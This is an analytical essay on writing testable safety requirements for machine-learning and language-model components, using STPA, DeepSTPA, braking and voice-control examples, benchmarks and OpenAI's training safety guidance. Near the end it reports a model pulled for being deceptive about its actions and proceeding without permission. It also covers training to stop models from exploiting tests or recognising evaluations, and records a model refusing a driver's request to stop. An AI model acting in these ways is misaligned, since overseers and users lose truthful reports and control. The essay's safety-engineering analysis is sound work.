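The best reply to these concerns is that the alternative, a threshold on the model itself, may be worse. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, so engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work. According to the 2024 version, the near-complete understanding this requires is infeasible for AI. A threshold on the model would then rest on testing alone, and no realistic amount of testing would be enough for a target such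 as 10⁻⁸ an hour. Engineers can, however, completely understand and verify a short program that compares a temperature with a limit.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance should aim at the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". This is a good reason to place the strictest requirement on a simple monitor, if that monitor can detect the hazard without relying on the AI component. Examples are a battery temperature limit with independent sensors and a geofence with trustworthy position data.

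Verification shows only that the monitor follows its rule. FAME's monitor missed the two pedestrians even though it worked as specified, because its rule did not cover them. A perception monitor that can recognise what is in the scene will probably need machine learning itself, and then it has the same weakness as the model it monitors.

A threshold on the model's error rate is useful even when the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, and it can be much looser than 10⁻⁸. In the landing example, 2,995 approaches without a hazardous error are enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Repeating that test after retraining would reveal if the network needed the monitor ten times as often as before.

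## Learned braking control: extending requirements to data and training

Checking a model's error rate against a limit can show that a retrained network has become worse, but not why. In STPA, loss scenarios are supposed to explain why. To find them, the analyst follows the control loop and asks whether the feedback was wrong, the controller misinterpreted it, the control algorithm selected the wrong action, or the command failed to arrive. If the diagram shows the neural network as a single box, the analyst can't explain why it selected the wrong action. The only remedies left are outside the network: checking its inputs, filtering its outputs or adding a human. This is one reason so few of Have Leash's requirements concerned the network.

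Qi and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned parts. In every paper, the smallest unit in the control structure was a whole component. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation. All 31 produced requirements, but only four produced test cases, so most left others to work out how to check the requirements. The 31 came from 144 papers returned by a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The search missed some relevant work, including Have Leash.

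### Opening the box

Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA. It adds detail about the life cycle by treating developers as controllers whose decisions shape the model, and about the model itself by treating the network's layers as separate functions. Their example is an emergency braking system in which a network uses reinforcement learning to learn when to brake.

The network is a deep Q-network. For each available action *a* in the current situation *s*, it estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward expected from then on if the car takes that action. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, it sometimes takes a random action instead (exploration), because it cannot learn the value of actions it never takes.

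The analysis follows the usual steps of STPA:

1. **Losses.** These are damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and injury to people.
2. **Control structure.** A developer designs the reward function and the simulated scenarios. These go into training, where the developer also chooses the network's architecture, the exploration policy and the settings of the replay buffer, a store of past experiences that the network learns from again. Evaluation and deployment follow. Feedback runs from each stage to earlier ones, so an analyst can trace a fault on the road back to a decision in development.
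3. **Unsafe control actions.** The developer designs an incomplete reward function or chooses wrong training settings. The braking component fails to give the correct signal. Within the network, a convolutional layer extracts too little from the image, or the value estimates are wrong.
4. **Causes.** For the wrong estimates, there are four: the network generalises poorly, it explores too much or too little, it needs too many examples, or it receives rewards too rarely to learn from them.
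5. **Requirements.** There are again four: augment the training data, balance exploration, use experience replay, and add intermediate rewards (reward shaping).

Suppose the true value of braking is −2 and that of not braking is −5. If the network estimates −4 and −3, the car doesn't brake. If it estimates −4 and −7, the car brakes. All four estimates are off by 2, so a limit on the size of the estimation error would be a poor acceptance criterion, because safety depends on which action ranks first.

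The requirements name techniques but set no thresholds. Two of them require an exploration policy and a replay buffer, which the control structure already contains, so they change nothing unless they specify how developers should configure these components. For example, a replay buffer holding ten experiences would satisfy the requirement as written.

A stricter requirement could come from the diagram. In the example, the network's output layer selects its action according to the exploration policy. If a 5% exploration rate remained active on the road and the car made ten decisions a second, it would choose a random action every two seconds on average. A tester can check by inspection that "the exploration rate in the released software is zero", but this requirement isn't among the four.

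Reward shaping needs a limit too. If developers try to prevent withheld braking by rewarding the car for slowing down near pedestrians, it may learn to brake unnecessarily for people who are safely on the pavement.

DeepSTPA also has weaker links from unsafe control actions to hazards and losses than standard STPA. It describes each unsafe control action by its source, type, action and context, but omits the fifth part in the STPA handbook, the link to a hazard. The braking example links unsafe control actions directly to losses. Some of its entries, such as a badly sized convolutional layer, are arguably causes of an unsafe control action rather than control actions.

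### How far the evaluation went

Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of emergency braking on six attributes. They rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in identifying hazards and causes and STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. These ratings are their own and are not supported by hazard counts or independent analysts. The earlier analysis covered a minimal system of sensors, a controller and actuators, so it predictably identified no causes inside a neural network.

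The DeepSTPA example does not compare braking networks trained with and without the four measures, so it doesn't show whether the measures would reduce collisions. It also doesn't show that any of the four causes affected this network. The causes are general weaknesses of reinforcement learning. An expert could have listed them without drawing a diagram, but DeepSTPA makes considering them a required part of the analysis.

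### Developers as controllers

Qi and colleagues probably overstate the limits of the original STPA when they argue that it can't identify errors such as an incomplete reward function because it doesn't model the life cycle. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to AI development as well as operation and found that its concepts and steps needed only a few adaptations. An analyst can represent a data team as a controller as easily as a flight crew. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* had already applied the method to two machine-learning systems, focusing particularly on social and ethical risks.

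Rismani and colleagues studied three systems and drew three control diagrams for each:

| System | Learned part | Who acts on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in preterm infants | Linear regression | A clinician |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | An insulin pump, with no human in between |
| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image model | An artist |

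They found three types of unsafe control action. A part may malfunction, such as when the pump can't release enough insulin. Someone may make a poor design decision or misuse the system. Or teams may fail to communicate, so developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to act on them before launch.

The sepsis system is the best example of a poor design decision. It is supposed to raise the alarm before clinicians suspect an infection, but the data team could select input variables that already contain information about the clinicians' suspicion, such as whether someone has ordered a blood culture. The model would do well in testing because the test records contain the same variable. On the ward, it would raise the alarm only after a clinician had ordered the culture, when the alarm was no longer needed.

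A data requirement that every input value have a timestamp earlier than the first recorded suspicion of sepsis can prevent this. A tester can check the requirement with a database query.

The image generator revealed a different weakness, a lack of feedback on data quality. A responsible-AI analyst gives safety requirements for the dataset to a product manager, who passes them on to data scientists. The data scientists don't report back to the analyst, who therefore can't tell whether the dataset meets the requirements. The requirements can be traced to the harm but not to evidence that they were met. Rismani and colleagues suggest that a formal approval step for data quality may be necessary.

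They also give a reason to be cautious about extending the analysis to individual layers. An STPA boundary should enclose things people can control. Developers choose the architecture and the data, but they don't directly control what the network learns from them. A requirement on the layers can therefore constrain their size and arrangement, but what the layers learn must be tested through the model's behaviour.

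The evidence for the method is limited. The lead author carried out the analyses, and four graduate students tried an early draft of the resulting guideline, PHASE. Nobody measured whether PHASE finds more hazards than another method. Rismani and colleagues do not seem to have published a new version since October 2024.

### Checking a design against its requirements

A requirement on development often has to be checked in documents and code. One example is an audit of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. According to the published data package, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), the assessors described the operating area, derived safety goals from a hazard analysis and used fault trees to break these goals down by component. They then wrote separate lists of requirements for conventional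 software and for machine learning.

In the audit, the assessors identified 58 safety requirements and judged 38 of them to be fulfilled at the design level. For each requirement, they listed suitable design choices, searched Apollo's perception software and documents for them, and recorded a verdict with reasons. "Fulfilled" therefore means that the design contains a suitable measure.

That is stronger evidence for conventional software than for a learned component. Finding a second camera in the design largely shows that a requirement for a backup camera is met, but when the requirement is reliable detection in rain, finding rainy images in the training plan is weak evidence of how many pedestrians the detector will miss. The total of 38 includes both kinds of verdict.

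Simulations of the Apollo driving software show failures that a design audit can't rule out. In one collision from *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the software detected a pedestrian and planned its path accordingly. It then lost track of the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that didn't account for the person. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. In another simulation, the car stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist. Assessors can tell from the design that a tracker is supposed to bridge missing frames, but they need tests to find out whether it bridges enough of them.

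### Where practitioners get stuck

*An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight practitioners from five companies and two academic researchers with industry experience. Six of the ten said that requirements on the variety or completeness of data were missing. One asked what was meant by an instruction to collect data in varying weather, and another asked how much of the data should be in darkness, rain or snow. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, which often follows undocumented habits.

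Monitors had similar gaps. Five interviewees had difficulty defining metrics for them, and one noted that a monitor in a car must run on very little computing power. A function developer with 20 years' experience objected that responsibility for safety had shifted to the monitor, and said the model and monitor should provide safety together.

Some interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One said this was because the supplier did not want to disclose the details. A car maker in this position couldn't carry out the layer-level part of DeepSTPA. It could still write requirements on data and training into the contract, but it would need the right to inspect the evidence that they were met.

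Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and they took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. But Heyn and colleagues offer a useful way to connect requirements on data with requirements on runtime monitors. If a data requirement sets a minimum image brightness, a monitor can measure brightness on the road and raise an alarm when it falls below the same value. The reason for the monitor's threshold is then on record, and anyone who changes the data requirement knows that the monitor must change too.

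### One unsafe control action, four addressees

As *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* argues, developers need safety requirements for every stage of the machine-learning life cycle, each related to the safety requirements of the surrounding system. The example below gives such requirements for one unsafe control action, in which the learned controller gives no brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path. The car travels at up to 50 km/h on a dry road, and the pedestrian is standing still and visible from at least 40 metres away. All values are invented.

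| Addressee | Loss scenario | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The simulator rarely produced pedestrians at dusk | At least 2,000 different training encounters with an average image brightness of 40 to 80, on a scale from 0 to 255 |
| Training | The reward function makes unnecessary braking too costly | The penalty for a collision is at least 99 times the penalty for unnecessary braking |
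| Model behaviour | The network gives no command for a visible pedestrian | A command before the pedestrian is closer than 26 m, with at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters at 95% confidence |
| Monitor | The network has given no command at 26 m | A separate radar check commands braking within 0.3 seconds in at least 99% of these cases, at 95% confidence |
| Monitor | The image is darker than any in the training data | If brightness stays below 40 for one second, the car alerts the driver and slows to 30 km/h, in at least 99% of cases at 95% confidence |

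The required number of training encounters comes from an experiment. Suppose the developers train the network with different numbers of dusk encounters and measure its failure rate on separate ones. It fails in 1.1% of cases with 500 training encounters, 0.4% with 1,000, 0.08% with 2,000 and 0.07% with 4,000. The behaviour requirement permits 0.1%, so 2,000 is the smallest number tested that meets it. This result holds only for that network and simulator. The encounters must also differ in person, street and movement, not just brightness.

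The penalty ratio follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake, *C* the penalty for a collision and *B* the penalty for unnecessary braking. Assume that braking always prevents the collision. Not braking then has an expected cost of *pC*, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Braking is better when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*).

With *C* = 99*B*, the car should brake once the probability of a collision exceeds 1%, and with *C* = 9*B*, once it exceeds 10%. Somebody has to decide that 1% is the right threshold, and the calculation must include any intermediate rewards because they can shift the threshold.

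At exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 brakings would be unnecessary. The set therefore also needs a limit on unnecessary braking, for example one in 1,000 encounters with people who stay on the pavement.

The requirement on the monitor makes the one on the network stricter. With the braking assumptions used for the pedestrian detector, the latest point for a decision to brake at 50 km/h on a dry road is about 21 metres from the pedestrian. The car travels another 4 metres during the monitor's 0.3 seconds, so the network must act by about 26 metres, which leaves a little to spare. If the network were allowed to wait until 21 metres, the monitor would respond at 17. The car needs about 19 metres to react and stop, since the 21 include a safety margin of 2, so it would be about 2 metres short and hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

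As with the landing system, demonstrating these limits takes 2,995 independent encounters without a failure and 299 independent failures, all caught. Together, the limits permit one uncaught failure in 100,000 encounters. This calculation doesn't use the data and training requirements.

### Are training requirements only proxies?

Their absence from the calculation supports the serious objection that, if behaviour is what matters, we should test behaviour and leave the training to the developers. A network trained on 2,000 dusk encounters with the right penalties can still fail to brake, while another that has seen only 1,500 might brake perfectly.

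The objection is right that meeting a data requirement can't justify a looser limit on behaviour, because the number of training images isn't enough to infer a failure rate. Requirements that specify a technique can even do harm, because a developer who must use experience replay may have to reject a better method.

But a behaviour test is also an indirect measure of what happens on the road, and it can share the training data's faults. The sepsis model would pass any test on records containing the revealing variable. A single query about timestamps would expose the problem, but more test records of the same kind wouldn't. Similarly, if a simulator contains no pedestrians in wheelchairs, 2,995 successful encounters in it provide no evidence of how the braking system would respond to them. In such cases, the requirement on data protects the validity of the test.

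Monitors also rely on proxies such as image brightness, which doesn't show whether the network has missed someone. Without proxies, there would be very little to check in a car on the road.

Training requirements can also save time, though they don't replace the final test. Developers can count dusk encounters before they train the network, and if it later fails at dusk, they know which data and penalties it learned from.

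Developers can check whether a proxy is worth keeping by comparing networks trained with and without the measure. Each network counts as one trial, however many encounters it faces, because training runs with different random starting points can give different results. If the measure made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five networks trained with it would fail less often than all five trained without it. With only one network of each kind, as Have Leash planned, the network trained with the measure would still do better half the time.

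## Language models in vehicles and products: requirements on open-ended output

Every image given to a pedestrian detector has a right answer, at least in principle, because a person is either there or not. A language model produces free text or a plan, and several outputs may be acceptable for the same input. If a driver remarks that the vehicle in front is "weird", slowing down and changing lanes could both be sensible. Someone therefore has to decide which outputs are errors before testers can count them.

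The company that builds a product has usually not built the language model in it. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) assesses proposals to let language models control cars. It separates upstream problems, which arise in the general-purpose model, from downstream ones, which arise when a company puts the model into a particular vehicle. A carmaker that buys access to a model controls neither its data nor its training, but can still test its behaviour and set requirements on a monitor, the rest of the car and the driver. Feakins and colleagues expect runtime monitoring and the choice of model to become more important as a result, which adds to the risk of relying too heavily on one monitor.

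A safety case from the model's developer doesn't close this gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to deployment "in a given context", and the developer doesn't know each car's context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for such cases, defines "developer" to exclude companies that build products on the models.

The model may also change after the tests. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights and routing of hosted models can change without notice. A carmaker therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version available and announce changes, so that the carmaker can repeat its acceptance tests before switching.

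### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source research system for controlling a car by voice. A speech recogniser turns the driver's words into text, a language model selects one of several prepared scripts, and the script operates the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorway, intersection and parking scenarios, and repeated this with four models:

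| Model | Average time to command | Longest time | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. Feakins and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are entirely unsuitable for cars. That is a strong conclusion, given that they tested one such model in one configuration and gave up testing a second because it was too slow. Thirty commands are also weak evidence about rare delays. Even if all thirty stay within a time limit, up to 9.5% of all commands could exceed it, at 95% confidence.

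The last column measures agreement with the keyword rule, not accuracy. The rule responds to "Please speed up" by moving the car into the left lane, and all four models did the same, so a lane change that nobody requested counts as agreement. Feakins and colleagues use the rule only to compare the models' consistency.

Individual outputs are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, which in STPA terms is a withheld command. In the Claude run, the speech recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a left lane change, which is a command given where it could do harm. Feakins and colleagues present such cases as evidence that these failures can happen, but don't estimate how often.

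### Where the two standards fall short

Their safety argument concerns one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes, value misalignment and latency. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as agreement of the AI system's behaviour with human values and with "the expected human intent of the system". According to Feakins and colleagues, the standard covers value alignment in only a few short sections. It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing.

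A carmaker can do only some of these. Reward modelling requires further training, which is expensive and mostly done earlier in the supply chain. For a bought-in model, value specification amounts to writing a system prompt (standing instructions in plain text), and nobody has shown that this is enough in a safety-critical setting. Feakins and colleagues also leave open how a safety monitor for misalignment would work, so that branch of their argument is unfinished.

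For latency, they use ISO 21448 and list faster computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring as controls. They call this branch incomplete too, because most of the models respond too slowly for safe steering. Engineers know how to specify a response time, but for value alignment they first have to work out what to specify.

### A requirement for each problem

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h must stop within 50 metres of a spoken request, braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. Braking takes 32 metres, and the remaining 18 allow 1.3 seconds to recognise the words and select the command. The table uses this limit, and its other values are also invented:

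| Part | Latency | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Dry city street, car at no more than 50 km/h | Same |
| Condition | The driver asks the car to stop | The driver asks the car to stop, and a separate check finds that stopping is safe |
| Metric | Time from the end of the request to the brake command | The command sent to the car |
| Threshold | At most 1.3 seconds | Stop, with no refusal and no other manoeuvre |
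| Window | One request | One request |
| Permitted failure probability | 1 request in 1,000 | 1 request in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |

All four models took longer than 1.3 seconds on average. At 30 km/h, the same calculation allows 4.6 seconds, which is about the longest time measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2. If a much longer test confirmed those times, the carmaker could restrict the feature to low speeds. A faster model alone would not be enough at 50 km/h, because speech recognition took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. A button would be better than any of these systems for stopping the vehicle.

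The latency requirement is much easier to test than the other. Latency can be measured the same way whatever the driver says, so testers can automate the required 2,995 failure-free trials. Conventional software can also enforce part of the requirement by discarding commands that arrive too late. A lane change that was safe when the driver requested it may be dangerous 105 seconds later.

The alignment requirement is testable only because it covers a request with an obvious right response. A system could meet it by stopping whenever the driver speaks, so the requirements must also limit manoeuvres that nobody requested. For example, the surrounding system must ensure that the car does not change lanes if the recogniser produces no text.

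For the remark about the "weird" vehicle, testers would have to list acceptable and forbidden actions for each traffic situation. Increasing the distance might always be acceptable, changing lanes only if the next lane is free, and speeding up never. The requirement could then limit the share of forbidden actions. But people will disagree about some of the lists, and thousands of test requests are weak evidence if real drivers phrase theirs differently. The definition in ISO/PAS 8800 is also difficult to apply when a driver wants to speed past a school, because that intent conflicts with other people's values.

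### Trail recommendations: the model or a filter

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies a modified STPA to a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. A language model receives the user's request, fetches trail data from an outside service and writes the answer. As far as Hong and colleagues know, the existing assistant's only safeguards are its system prompt and those built into ChatGPT.

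One of their examples starts from a user's loss, a lack of personalised service. The matching hazard is that the system doesn't adapt to users' preferences, and the constraint is that it must. Their mitigation is a feedback function that lets users rate the recommendations. Like most of their mitigations, it is part of the product around the model.

Another mitigation is a dashboard for monitoring performance. Hong and colleagues then examine the data scientists who choose the model version and identify upgrading the model without thorough analysis as an unsafe control action. The data scientists might trust the new version's improvements without checking how it works with the trail service. After reviewing such scenarios, Hong and colleagues add automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alerts, and monthly check-ins with the operator, which are a requirement on people.

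The hazard most likely to injure someone is that the assistant recommends trails "during hazardous conditions". The paper lists this hazard but includes mitigations for only three others. The loss here would be an injured hiker, and the constraint would be that the assistant must not recommend a trail that is closed or under a severe weather warning.

A developer could put this constraint in the system prompt, but Hong and colleagues treat the model as an unreliable component that may not follow instructions. A filter that looks up each trail before the user sees the answer would be more dependable. If the model writes free text, the filter would have to recognise phrases such as "the old path behind the waterfall", and would probably need a language model itself. If the model may output only trail numbers, and conventional software writes the list the user sees, the filter can simply check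 each number against a database.

Two requirements could follow, again with invented values. The filter must block every trail marked as closed or dangerous in data no more than an hour old. The model may propose such trails in at most 1 of 100 recommendations. This limit helps developers notice if a new version depends on the filter more often.

### Benchmark scores as acceptance criteria

A company that can't inspect a model may want to rely on its score in a published safety benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 such benchmarks. In 166 (79%), the main or only metric is a proportion of pass/fail results. Only 36 grade harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify their scale. Most test isolated exchanges, although products often involve long conversations.

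Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku. The table gives exposure as the expected number of unrefused harmful requests per million requests of all kinds:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Published exposure | Recomputed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
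| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,000 |

The last two published values don't follow from the formula, and correcting them makes sexual content the most frequent problem instead of violence. The general point still holds, since refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to an 800-fold difference in exposure. A refusal rate is also a poor metric for the car, because refusals improve the score on a benchmark of harmful requests, while the hazard in the car is refusing a request to stop.

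Justifying a threshold requires connecting the score to a loss. Yu and colleagues do this for copyright claims against a medium-sized platform. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the relevant benchmark tests. They multiply this rate by the share of adversarial queries (about 1%), the share of failures that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

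The calculation also works in reverse. A company willing to accept $1,000 a year could permit a failure rate of at most 0.044%, and demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take about 6,800 independent tests without a failure. The inputs are rough, since Yu and colleagues, for instance, count all jailbreak-style queries, whether or not they concern copyright. But a reviewer can challenge each factor, which isn't possible with a bare requirement for "a benchmark score of 99%".

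The permitted rate also depends on how many people use the product. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of suicide-attempt scenarios. Yu and colleagues still estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol could do about 14 times as much harm as Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assign ChatGPT 59% of use and Claude 3%. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades matched an expert's in 77% of 30 sampled cases.

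Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin. A benchmark score alone can then justify rejecting a model, but not accepting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that fits this view. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

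Tests did stop a later release, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explains that the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. It was more often deceptive about its actions, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. "No worse than the previous model" is a measurable criterion even when nobody can define a tolerable rate of deception, but it permits whatever risk the previous model posed.

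### How OpenAI distributes the burden

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which divide the work into three parts:

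| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove training tasks that reward cheating; penalise attempts to exploit the test environment; set blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests |
| Containment | Attack the company's own sandboxes with partly trained models and close the gaps |
| Monitoring | Detect misaligned actions live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically; keep records that nobody can alter |

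OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence, so requirements apply to the model and its training as well as to the monitor. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. A carmaker could use the resulting documents when choosing a supplier, but they would not show that the model stops when asked.

The clearest numbers are for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both time limits are testable, but they start only after the system detects something, so they don't cover behaviour it misses. The report gives no comparable figure for alignment.

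According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. A practical reason is that a model working on a customer's computer can't remain in a sealed sandbox. But OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, the hardest of these properties to measure, when more people are exposed to the model's errors.

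OpenAI has since proposed common checks for all developers of advanced AI, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not set a threshold.

### Language models that perform STPA

Language models can also help write the requirements. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 1,159 hazards for the trail assistant from 145 losses, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. People supervised the merging of these into 50 and made the difficult decision of which three to pursue.

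Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with published analyses by human experts for two systems, emergency braking and the management of electricity demand. They tried three ways of working:

| Way of working | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Some new ones, but not all of the experts' |
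| A separate request for each step, with no review of the answers | All of the experts' and more |
| Experts review each answer before the next request | The most |

Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is inadequate without human intervention but may outperform human experts if used carefully. The best results came from experts working with ChatGPT, which took more time and skill, so they don't show that ChatGPT can replace the experts. The experts' analysis used for comparison was also weak in places. One of its entries for the braking system lists braking too long or too short as causing a hazard, without giving a context in which this would apply.

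A prompt that named the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with no guidance, but produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general-purpose prompt. Human reviewers judged which answers were correct. The experiments did not go on to loss scenarios or safety requirements.

The tool that Tetteh and colleagues published in July 2026 leaves less of the structure to the language model. For every control action, conventional software creates an entry for each of the four ways the action can be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The model therefore can't silently skip a category, though it can still leave a control action out of the diagram.

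On three conventional systems, the tool listed from 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody checked how many of these were correct or important, so the larger number may not mean a better analysis. Tetteh and colleagues had no baseline from human experts, and they state that a qualified reviewer must stay involved because the tool can miss hazards or misjudge their severity.

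Reviewers also need to look at the empty entries. With one model, eight responses broke off early, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The record shows what happened, but someone reading only the finished table could mistake these failures for judgements that there was no hazard.

The tool also checks whether constraints are measurable, flagging words such as "adequate" and "timely" as errors. A similar check would have helped Have Leash, whose requirements relied heavily on the word "reasonable". But a language model can satisfy the check by inventing a number. The tool's example of a good constraint requires a warning within 200 milliseconds, and only someone who knows how fast the hazard develops can tell whether that is soon enough.
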